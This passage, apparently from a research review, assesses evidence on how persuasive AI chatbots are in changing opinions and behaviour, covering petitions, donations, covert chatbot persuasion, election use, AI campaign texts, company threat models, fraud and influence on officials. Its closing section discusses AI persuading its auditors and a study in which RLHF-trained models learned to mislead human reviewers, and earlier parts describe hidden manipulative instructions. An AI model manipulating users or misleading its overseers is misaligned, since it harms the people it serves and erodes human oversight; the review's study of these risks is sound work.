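Lin and colleagues reported that about a third of the effect on candidate preference remained after more than a month, but their method could have overstated how much lasted. They tested whether people whose answers had moved during the conversation still differed from their starting answers later. Someone who carelessly put 40 at the start, when they meant 50, would answer 50 after the conversation and again a month later. That would look like lasting persuasion even if the chatbot had no effect. Comparing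 the two randomly assigned groups directly avoids this problem. In that comparison, 26% of the effect remained, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

In the donation follow-up, four and a half months after the conversation, participants received a new £1 bonus and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. Although the conversation had led people to give the first time, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision.

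How much this fading matters depends on the action. A voter persuaded in March could return to their earlier view before voting in November, but a petition signature or a donation stands even if the person changes their mind a month later.

### Whether facts lead people to act

The petition study and the donation trial, which share several authors, seem to conflict on whether information changes behaviour. In the petition study, giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of the eight ways to get their signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that information drives attitudes but not behaviour. In the donation trial, however, the AI that raised three times as much as the professionals was instructed to persuade with information.

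Part of the answer is that the fundraising AI gave a different kind of information. It focused on what a donation would achieve rather than on why child poverty is bad, which few people dispute. Someone who already cares about children may give nothing because they doubt that 50p will make any difference, and a concrete fact can remove that doubt. In the petition study, however, facts of this kind worked better than facts about the issue but no better than planning or small commitments.

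The donation trial also tested only one set of instructions, so it cannot show that the facts were what persuaded people. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive approaches they were asked about. The widest gap was in helping people plan how to act, which the AI had not been told to do. But people who have just given money may rate everything about the conversation more highly.

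The petition study's conclusion is also a little too strong. A chatbot that relied on facts about the issue still raised signing by 16.2 points. In the September experiment, prompts of that kind did about as well as the others, at roughly 12 points against 13, so the evidence that facts are worse comes mainly from March. Together the two papers support the narrower claim that adding facts about an issue changes more opinions without producing more action. A proper test would randomly vary the number and type of facts, keep the request the same, and count donations.

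Results from two chatbots that gave information without taking sides fit this narrower claim. Macdonald (2026) describes experiments by Semra Sevi and colleagues with nearly 2,900 young Americans with no party affiliation. A chatbot that explained the parties' positions improved participants' knowledge of the issues they cared about by around 13 percentage points, but had little effect on which party they preferred or whether they intended to vote. BallotBot, which answered voters' questions about ballot measures, had no clear effect on whether people said they had voted. Neither chatbot was designed to mobilise people, so these results provide little evidence about chatbots that are.

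### Manipulation, shopping and conspiracy theories

Persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation gets around their judgement by deceiving them (Simon, 2026, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*). Canfer Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied manipulation in *Evaluating language models for harmful manipulation* (2026), with about 10,000 participants in the UK, the United States and India. A model told to manipulate people did so, and it changed both beliefs and behaviour in conversations about public policy, finance and health. The results varied by subject and by country. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict how well it succeeded, which is another reason to measure what people do instead of inferring it from what the AI writes.

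The largest effect on a choice comes from shopping. *Commercial persuasion in AI-mediated conversations* (Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which people picked an e-book from a catalogue where a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. About 22% picked a sponsored book when they used an ordinary search page, which is close to chance. About 61% did when a chatbot promoted those titles, and most people did not notice the steering. Redirecting a choice that someone is about to make is much easier than getting them to do something they had not planned, and these participants had already decided to take a book and probably had no strong preference among hundreds of unfamiliar ones.

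People's beliefs can also change without much effect on what they tell others. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could shift belief substantially in either direction. But when participants wrote mock social media posts afterwards, only the AI that argued against the theory had much effect on what they wrote. People who had become more inclined to believe a conspiracy theory did not promote it much more, perhaps because they worried about looking foolish. A survey of beliefs alone would have made the two AIs look about equally influential.

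### How much the experiments may exaggerate

Researchers paid the participants in all these experiments. Earning about £12 an hour gives someone an incentive to keep talking to a chatbot about electoral reform that ordinary phone users don't have. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that getting people to engage may be a bigger obstacle than finding the right technique. If only one in 100 targeted people had the conversation, the 19.7-point effect would shrink to about 0.2 points when averaged over everyone targeted (the intention-to-treat effect).

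The acts were also easy. Signing a petition takes a minute, and the donations came out of a bonus participants had just received. The chatbot had the weakest effect on the one task that required steady effort. People who had talked to it made 2.3 more clicks out of a possible 100, and the difference was no longer significant without the petition on child poverty. However, people did not become much less generous when more money was at stake. With bonuses of £2 or £4, the chatbot raised the average donation by 12p, compared with 8p across all bonus sizes. But even £4 is a small sum, and the researchers agree that the results may not carry over to decisions that demand more of people.

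Timing may have helped the chatbots more than either of these. Participants could act within moments of the conversation, before they forgot it, heard the other side or got distracted. People usually vote or get vaccinated days or weeks later, and have to travel to do it. In the trial with Chinese parents, far more had made an appointment after two weeks than had got the vaccine. In these studies, only the second donation decision directly tested whether a conversation affects a later act, and there was no effect. But some acts don't involve a delay. Anyone who can pay from the phone they are chatting on is in much the same position as a participant in the donation trial.

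Participants may also have wanted to please the researchers. After hearing about a petition for seven minutes, they could easily guess what result the researchers hoped for. In the election experiments, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

Hackenburg and colleagues reply that politeness can't easily explain an effect on opinion that lasts for months. That is a good argument for the 1.9 points that lasted, but it doesn't apply to the 11 points that disappeared, which could have been real persuasion that wore off or partly politeness all along. It also doesn't apply to the donations, since that effect was undetectable at the follow-up.

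There are better reasons to think that the effects on behaviour were mostly real. People are unlikely to give away money, or give a campaign group their email address, just to please a stranger who runs surveys. People who talked to the canvassers had just as much reason to please the researchers, and they gave much less. A desire to please should also have raised stated support at least as much as signing, since stating support requires no commitment, but in the petition study stated support hardly changed. A stricter test would have the charity write to participants a few weeks later, without mentioning the study, and count how many give.

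## How many people persuasive AI reaches in ordinary life

Everyone in those experiments talked to the chatbot because researchers had paid them to. In ordinary life, the total impact of a message is its reach multiplied by its effect:

total impact = people reached × average effect per person reached

A weak message can therefore have a larger total effect than a strong one if enough people see it. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) studied stories about COVID-19 vaccines on Facebook in early 2021. They ran survey experiments with 18,725 people to estimate how much different headlines lowered the intention to get vaccinated, then combined the results with Facebook's data on views of 13,206 links. False stories that fact-checkers had flagged did more harm per view than unflagged stories that encouraged doubts about vaccines, but they made up only about 0.3% of the views. The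 unflagged stories had an estimated total effect 46 times as large. One of them, an accurate newspaper report about a doctor who died after vaccination, had nearly 55 million views, over six times as many as all the flagged stories together.

These totals are projections. The experiments measured people's intentions to get vaccinated right after they read a headline, and nobody checked whether they later did. But the ratio of 46 depends mostly on the view counts, which are much more reliable.

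Ben Tappin argues in a 2025 essay, *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, that this pattern is typical. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than ordinary content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. AI conversations seem to fit this pattern. In the *Science* study, a conversation moved opinions about one and a half times as much as a written message did, but far fewer people will spend nine minutes debating policy with a chatbot than will glance at a post.

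### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued in secret

A company that runs a popular chatbot would not need to persuade anyone to start a conversation, because its users already talk to it every day. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or sinus treatments. Users noticed immediately, but they might not notice if a chatbot were given a subtler instruction.

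Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested such an instruction in a field experiment. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week about whatever they liked.

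The first group used an ordinary version of the chatbot. The second used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The third used the ordinary version for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey. The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and it is easy to mention in conversations about jobs or money.

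| Outcome | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of UBI (three questions) | 0.034 SD (95% interval about 0 to 0.069) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same, on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Share taking the chatbot's side on a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The hidden arguments had about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation, and even that effect is uncertain. It is statistically significant by a one-tailed test, but its confidence interval just reaches zero, and seven weekly surveys during the study detected no effect and no sign of one building up.

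### Few openings and weak arguments

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the second group to encounter UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to every participant's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. They calculated that reaching that many people without those changes would have taken another 11 weeks. The chatbot brought up UBI in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

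Low exposure explains only part of the weak result. Under a stricter measure that counted people as exposed only if the chatbot argued the assigned side, the hidden instruction raised exposure by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.068 SD on the people it reached, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but their opinions did not change more.

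One reason is that the hidden arguments were short. The sentences that mentioned UBI totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open conversations. A side experiment suggests that the setting mattered too, and that a hidden instruction can work when the conversation is about the subject it is meant to promote. When the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to be positive about it, opinions moved by 0.17 SD, and the shift was still 0.10 SD three weeks later.

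The comparison also favours the open conversation because people gave their opinions moments after it ended, but might have seen a hidden argument weeks before the survey. Among participants who had an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. Fading over time probably explains some of the gap, though these participants were not a random subset and the estimate is still well below 0.36 SD.

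### Whether users would leave

Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion would also hurt a company commercially. People in the covert group were more likely than users of the ordinary chatbot to think their chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it and 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it.

But this is a change in what people said they would do. During the eight weeks, they sent about as many messages as the others and trusted the chatbot about as much. The researchers were paying them to use it, so this doesn't prove they would have kept using it without payment. People can also notice an attempt at persuasion and still be persuaded. Participants easily recognised the open conversation as persuasive, and it influenced them far more.

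The experiment covered one issue and did not measure political behaviour. This omission matters because chatbots in the petition experiments had large effects on signing but barely changed opinions. A chatbot with a hidden instruction to remind one party's supporters to vote would not need to argue for anything, and this trial provides little evidence of how well such reminders would work.

Some features of the design probably made persuasion easier. People hold unusually weak opinions on UBI, participants were paid to chat often, and the researchers added features to steer them towards economics. Velez and colleagues would expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. Other features could have made persuasion harder. The instruction was deliberately restrained, the model had no special training in persuasion, and people had used the service for only a month beforehand.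 They also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. A company that trained its model to persuade, or fed it biased sources, might get a larger effect.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk. The experiments clearly overstate how much an average user's opinion will change. But a small effect on every user can add up to more than a large effect on a few. The open conversation had roughly ten times the effect of the hidden instruction, so the hidden instruction would change average opinion more if fewer than about one user in ten agreed to the open conversation.

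About half of American adults use chatbots. If one company served half of those users and shifted their support for some policy by 1 percentage point, support among all adults would move by 0.25 points. That is similar in size to Fox News's estimated effect on the national vote in 2000. But the 1-point shift is an estimate for a policy that most people had hardly thought about, and the true effect could easily be zero. Anyone who doesn't control a chatbot would also have to find users first.

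### The cost of starting a conversation

Chen and colleagues tried to measure that cost in their 2025 working paper. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as a video of a human advocate or real campaign advertisements. In the first experiment, both a chatbot and a three-minute video raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower college fees by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later.

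The researchers then bought advertisements from Meta, Facebook's parent company, inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost less when they offered $1 for taking part, and less still when they recruited from a paid survey panel. They divided each method's cost per conversation by the expected lasting effect to get a cost per persuaded voter.

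| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid chat through a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chat for $1 through a Meta advertisement | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chat through a survey panel | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

Chatbots cost less per persuaded voter only because of the adjustment in the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's survey effect would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest answer, 1%, because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident. They applied no discount to the chatbot. With the median answer, the YouTube advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Applying the same 14% to the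 chatbot would raise its cost to between $340 and $530.

The chatbot may need a smaller discount, since somebody who chooses to chat is probably paying more attention than somebody waiting for a video to start. But the researchers found that people who came through Meta engaged less than survey participants did, so applying no discount would be too generous. The ranking in the table therefore depends on the size of the chatbot's discount, which nobody has measured. A "persuaded voter" here is someone whose opinion on a policy changed, which is easier than changing their vote.

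The finding about scale is more solid. Of 8,253 Meta users who saw the $1 offer, only 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations, which Chen and colleagues estimated would persuade 57,000 people spread across the country.

### What people ask chatbots before an election

Chatbots can reach voters without recruiting them when voters bring their own questions, but few voters did this before the congressional elections of November 2026. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026, Pew Research Center) reports that in an October survey of 5,273 American adults, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the elections. In a May poll described in caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 15% of registered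 voters said they planned to get political information from chatbots. The two surveys asked different groups different questions, but some of the difference may be another case of people not doing what they intended.

Most of the 8% of U.S. adults who used AI chatbots for election information wanted facts. About three-quarters looked up candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had come across elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). That 40% is only about 3% of all adults.

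Chat records give much lower figures. Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in late September. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75% touched on politics or social issues in a broad sense, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that between 5% and 18% of queries in data from Grok and ChatGPT were political, according to Bode and Groome's *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (2026). Those users, too, asked for facts much more often than for judgements.

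The survey and the chat records measure different things. Someone who has 200 conversations during a campaign and asks for voting advice in one of them has used only 0.5% of their conversations for it, but may still follow the advice. A share of conversations from a week in September also misses the increase as the election approaches. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, from the newsletter freesystems, reports that the share of conversations about politics rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May. On election day in November, more than 5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, roughly ten times September's share, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

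Anthropic also found that people were much more likely to want help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures, where they had less information. A biased chatbot would probably have the most influence there. Velez and colleagues point out that people who discuss politics with a chatbot are likely to be politically engaged and therefore hard to persuade. But an engaged voter may have firm views on the Senate race and none on a county judge. A voter who asks for help with the judge faces a choice like the one in the e-book experiment.

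### Advertisements made with AI

Campaigns used AI far more visibly in their advertising. Travis Ridout and Michael Franz, who track political advertisements, had counted almost 170 made with AI by early October, backed by $80 million in spending (2026, *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*). The number of ads passed 200 later that month (Dale Leal 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*). Spending reached $187 million in the end, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle (Deck 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice that they used AI (Rogelberg 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

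The $187 million paid for showing the advertisements. AI makes a video cheaper to produce, but a campaign still pays the usual price to show it to viewers. The rise in spending therefore shows that campaigns used AI advertisements in place of conventional ones or in addition to them, not that they found a cheaper way to reach voters.

After the election, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. The election results make the headline plausible. Republican-affiliated groups had produced 90% of the AI advertisements, and the party lost heavily. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates most often imitated in deepfakes (realistic fake videos), won his Senate race in Texas.

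Results like these can't show whether the advertisements worked. Republicans might have lost by more without them, and a party that expects to lose may be more willing to experiment. No randomised trial of the 2026 advertisements seems to have established whether they worked. A better reason to expect small effects is that conventional advertisements have small effects in American general elections, and using AI to make an advertisement gives viewers little new reason to change their vote.

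### Text messages that answer back

A growing number of campaigns also used AI to exchange text messages with voters. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia whose campaign did this, told CBS News that he was personally "pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that someone was listening (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reported that Convos, which sells such a service, worked on ten campaigns in its first year and aimed for more than 100 in 2026.

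The best-documented case is that year's race for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court. Defend Our Courts, a group that supported the Democratic-aligned candidate Chris Taylor, hired Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded. That response rate, about 0.9%, is almost the same as for Chen and colleagues' advertisement. Taylor won by a large margin, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, so a few hundred votes would not have changed the result.

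These are the organisers' own figures, and they count conversations rather than votes. Another supplier, Vector Political, gave WNYC a higher reply rate of 5% to 10%, but said only 10% to 20% of the people who reply exchange ten or more texts. That would be 0.5% to 2% of everyone contacted. The company also said it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. Some of the other replies may have been requests to stop.

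People's dislike of AI campaigning could keep these numbers low. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK to judge a description of campaign contact. People rated contact by a chatbot as less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom than contact by a human, and openly persuasive contact as worse than informative contact. They also thought less of the organisation behind it. However, the use of AI did not clearly make them less willing to take part, and willingness bears most directly on reach. People were also judging a hypothetical approach, and they may respond differently to a real text.

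### From a million texts to votes

Suppose a campaign texts a million people and 1.9% reply, about twice the rate in Wisconsin. Suppose also that these conversations win the candidate three extra votes for every 100 people who reply. The campaign would gain 1,000,000 × 0.019 × 0.03 = 570 votes.

Three points is a high assumption for a famous candidate, since the Harris and Trump chatbots combined shifted stated votes by no more than that. It might be too low when voters know little about either candidate. The table changes one or two inputs at a time.

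| Change to the example | Extra votes |
|---|---|
| None | 570 |
| 0.9% reply, as in Wisconsin | 270 |
| 10% reply, the top of Vector Political's range | 3,000 |
| Effect of 1 point, because most of it fades before polling day | 190 |
| Effect of 10 points, because the candidates are little known | 1,900 |
| 100,000 texts, in a smaller race | 57 |
| 0.9% reply and an effect of 1 point | 90 |
| 10% reply and an effect of 10 points | 10,000 |

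The last row is very unlikely because a 10% reply rate would include many people who send a word or two and stop, and an effect measured in a full conversation would not apply to them. The people who reply may also be unusually fond of arguing about politics, or already support the candidate. If they already support the candidate, the conversation could mobilise them but would win over few opponents.

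Even 570 votes would have changed Florida's result in 2000, but they would not be cheap. VoteAmerica's figures for ordinary texts in 2018 imply a cost of about 22 cents per person contacted. At that price, texting a million people would cost roughly $220,000, or nearly $400 for each of the 570 votes, not counting the cost of the AI.

The 981,000 people who never reply could matter more than those who do. The first text tells them that an election is coming, as an ordinary reminder would. If it raised their turnout by 0.25 percentage points, as Vote.org's texts did in 2018, about 2,450 more of them would vote. That is over four times as many votes as the conversations won, although voters the campaign considers undecided would probably split between the candidates.

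## What the evidence implies for AI threat models

A threat model describes who could cause a harm, how they would do it, and how much damage would follow. AI companies use threat models to decide what to test before they release a system, and they disagree about whether to test for persuasion.

Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked persuasion as a possible source of catastrophe, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, removed it. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A severe harm is one that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet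 these criteria but did not explain which ones it failed, though it stressed the definition of severe harm and argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split over the new framework as a whole. Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to dropping persuasion from the framework and, more generally, to defending only against threats that people can already describe in detail.

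A year later, OpenAI again listed harmful manipulation as a risk, this time as one of four systemic risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. The framework sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. But OpenAI has set risk levels only for the other three risks, and calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

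There is a good argument for monitoring, since an influence campaign's success depends largely on its audience, which no test of a model can measure. But a company that monitors its users sees what they write and rarely sees what their readers do. In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts promoting a fake think tank, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) could say only that the campaign seemed to have reached relatively small audiences. Nobody can monitor a model that users have downloaded and run themselves. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after a model got into outside systems during a cybersecurity test.

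Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, so that additional harm on a severe scale could reasonably follow. The company calls the threshold exploratory and argues against very costly security for such models because the harm would unfold relatively slowly and society could defend itself. The threshold covers only people who interact with the model, so it leaves out propaganda that someone writes with AI and posts elsewhere. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also includes persuasion and manipulation among its seven areas of critical risk.

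The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines harmful manipulation to include attempts to influence high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that providers must always assess. The Commission describes the Code as a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and the Code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

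The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of the research, found little evidence that AI-generated content was manipulating people at scale, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That finding is fair but offers only limited reassurance, because few studies have looked for effects on behaviour outside an experiment.

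### How Google DeepMind tests for manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues' study of manipulation is the most detailed public test. Participants rated their view of a policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100. They then either talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side, or turned over cards that favoured one side. The comparison is demanding because it measures what a conversation adds beyond one-sided information.

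Afterwards, participants could say they would sign a petition, give part of a roughly $3 bonus to a campaign group, stake another bonus on an investment, or give up money for a trial of a supplement. The organisations and products were fictitious, but participants did not learn this until the end.

On public policy, the AI changed more views than the cards did and made people more willing to sign, but it had no detectable effect on donations. On finance, it changed beliefs and got more people to stake money. On health, it sometimes changed beliefs but had no detectable effect on either kind of action. In India, beliefs about policy and health strengthened less than elsewhere, yet people were more likely to commit to acting. Measuring only beliefs would not have revealed these differences.

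Telling the model to manipulate people usually made it no more effective, although it raised the share of its replies that used manipulative tactics from 8.8% to 30.3% in the policy conversations. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in these experiments does not necessarily predict behaviour outside them.

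Someone who relies on an opinion experiment to judge a threat could overestimate or underestimate the likely harm. Which error is more likely depends on how the harm would come about.

### Swinging an election by changing minds

This threat model assumes that the opinion changes measured in experiments lead enough people to switch their votes to decide an election. In the experiment that comes closest to testing this, a chatbot raised Kamala Harris's share of stated votes by about 2 points. If a quarter of that effect lasted until polling day, a candidate would gain only half a point even if every voter talked to the chatbot. But only about one in a hundred people replied when campaigns and advertisements offered such a conversation, and the other side can use chatbots too.

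Opinion experiments therefore probably overestimate this threat in national elections. They overestimate it less in contests where voters know little about the candidates, and the overestimate could disappear if millions of people asked a biased assistant which local judge to vote for.

### Mobilising people who already agree

Opinion experiments are most likely to underestimate a threat when the people whose actions matter already hold the opinion being promoted. In the petition experiments, chatbots greatly increased signing but barely changed support. Signing takes a minute, though, and a simple reminder to vote typically raises turnout by only a few tenths of a percentage point, so the petition result is a poor estimate of how many extra votes a chatbot could produce. It is still better evidence than the opinion result about whether a chatbot could produce any.

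Google DeepMind's threshold may also miss this threat, because it refers to changes in both beliefs and behaviour. A chatbot that only reminded one party's supporters to vote could change an election result without changing anyone's beliefs about the candidates.

### Faking a crowd

In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026, Daniel Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha and colleagues warn of "swarms", large groups of AI-run accounts that keep the same identities over time, coordinate with one another and adapt to people's responses. They are mainly concerned that these accounts could create a false impression of what most people think. The assumption is that people will then change their own views or behaviour to match.

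One field experiment supports part of this. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) gave a random selection of new comments on a news site one fake upvote each. Their final ratings were about 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them. So a small false signal can influence what people do online, but voting on a comment takes almost no effort. In the Hong Kong protest experiment, by contrast, news of a larger crowd made students less likely to march.

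AI accounts can pass as people. Researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum in 2024 and 2025, and the moderators learned about it only when the researchers told them. But passing as a person does not guarantee an audience, as the Russian think tank shows.

A fake crowd may work better on an official who has to count messages. In a 2020 field experiment, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators, who replied to 15.4% of AI-written messages and 17.3% of human-written ones. But getting a reply is much easier than changing a vote. In 2017, the US communications regulator asked for public comments on internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments it received were fake. The regulator repealed the rules, as its chairman had already proposed.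 One student had submitted 7.7 million of the fake comments without modern AI, so writing them was not much of an obstacle even then.

Ordinary opinion experiments do not test whether fake accounts can create a false consensus, because each participant talks to one chatbot. Warnings about false consensus probably overestimate its effect on street protest. They may be more accurate for rankings, reviews and public consultations, where fake accounts can distort the count directly.

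### Raising the rate of rare violence

In this threat model, only a few people need to act. As in the difficulty model, a persuasive effect too small for any survey to detect could produce a large relative increase in attacks. The studies of Facebook, Twitter and Rwandan radio are the closest evidence, but they measure the effects of whole platforms or months of broadcasts, so their estimates probably overstate the effect of a single message.

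A small average effect on opinion is therefore not evidence of safety, and treating it as such will probably lead people to underestimate the risk. Official definitions of harm can also miss deaths that are spread across many incidents. If a chatbot led 35 more people a year to carry out separate attacks, dozens could die without any one attack passing OpenAI's threshold of 50 deaths. No study has estimated how much chatbots affect the rate of violence, so it is unclear how large the underestimate is.

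### Defrauding or recruiting individuals

A fraudster needs to persuade only a small fraction of the people they contact. They can also stay in touch for weeks, so an effect that would fade after a single conversation may not have time to fade.

The most relevant experiment comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel et al., 2025), a study of scams in which a stranger builds an online relationship before asking for money. Participants exchanged messages over several days with both an AI and a human operator, without knowing which was which. They trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with a harmless request from it, compared with 18% for the human. There were only 22 participants, so this is a difference of about ten people to four and could be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that AI can do the long, repetitive part of such a scam at least as well as a person.

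In another 2025 study, Fred Heiding and Simon Lermen sent AI-written scam emails to 108 older volunteers, and 11% clicked on a link. No one lost money in either experiment. Clicking a link or agreeing to a harmless request is easier than sending savings to a stranger, so these rates are far higher than the share of people who would lose money.

Fraud already causes large losses. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024, including about $6.6 billion from investment fraud. These totals exclude unreported losses and don't show how much of the fraud involved AI. AI could increase losses by making each scam more convincing or by letting the same number of criminals hold many more conversations. If a campaign contacted a million people and one in a thousand paid $5,000, it would bring in $5 million, even though an effect on 0.1% of people would be indistinguishable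 from zero in an opinion experiment.

Most of this harm would also fall outside the official thresholds. The FBI total is below the threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and thousands of separate frauds are unlikely to count as a single incident under OpenAI's newer document. OpenAI reserves the Preparedness Framework for catastrophes, so this gap doesn't make it wrong, but we can infer little about the danger to individuals from its omission of persuasion.

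Like fraud, recruitment for crime needs few people and may not need to change their politics. Dylan Earl, who organised a 2024 arson attack on a London warehouse holding aid for Ukraine, had been in contact with Russia's Wagner Group over Telegram. The case shows that strangers can arrange serious crimes by text message, but it doesn't show whether an AI recruiter would succeed more often than a human one.

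### Swaying powerful people and those who oversee AI

An AI influence campaign doesn't need a mass audience if its target is one minister or one safety reviewer. This threat depends on whether AI can persuade people with expertise and responsibility well enough to change an important decision.

Information alone can change what officials do. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort and colleagues told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters help collect taxes, which made their towns about 10 percentage points more likely to send the letters. But the information was true, the policy was cheap, and few mayors had a reason to oppose it. An attempt to change a decision about war or a company's most valuable product would meet far more resistance.

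Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to various groups of human persuaders. The AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, but it did not disappear. The researchers warn that an AI with harmful goals could use persuasion on the people who audit it. Their participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so applying the findings to auditors is an extrapolation.

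Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to oversight in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF is a common way to train a model to produce answers people approve of. After the model was trained this way, reviewers with limited time accepted its incorrect answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming problems. Nobody had instructed the model to mislead them. Overseers also have to decide whether to approve answers, so this is better evidence about oversight than any political opinion survey.

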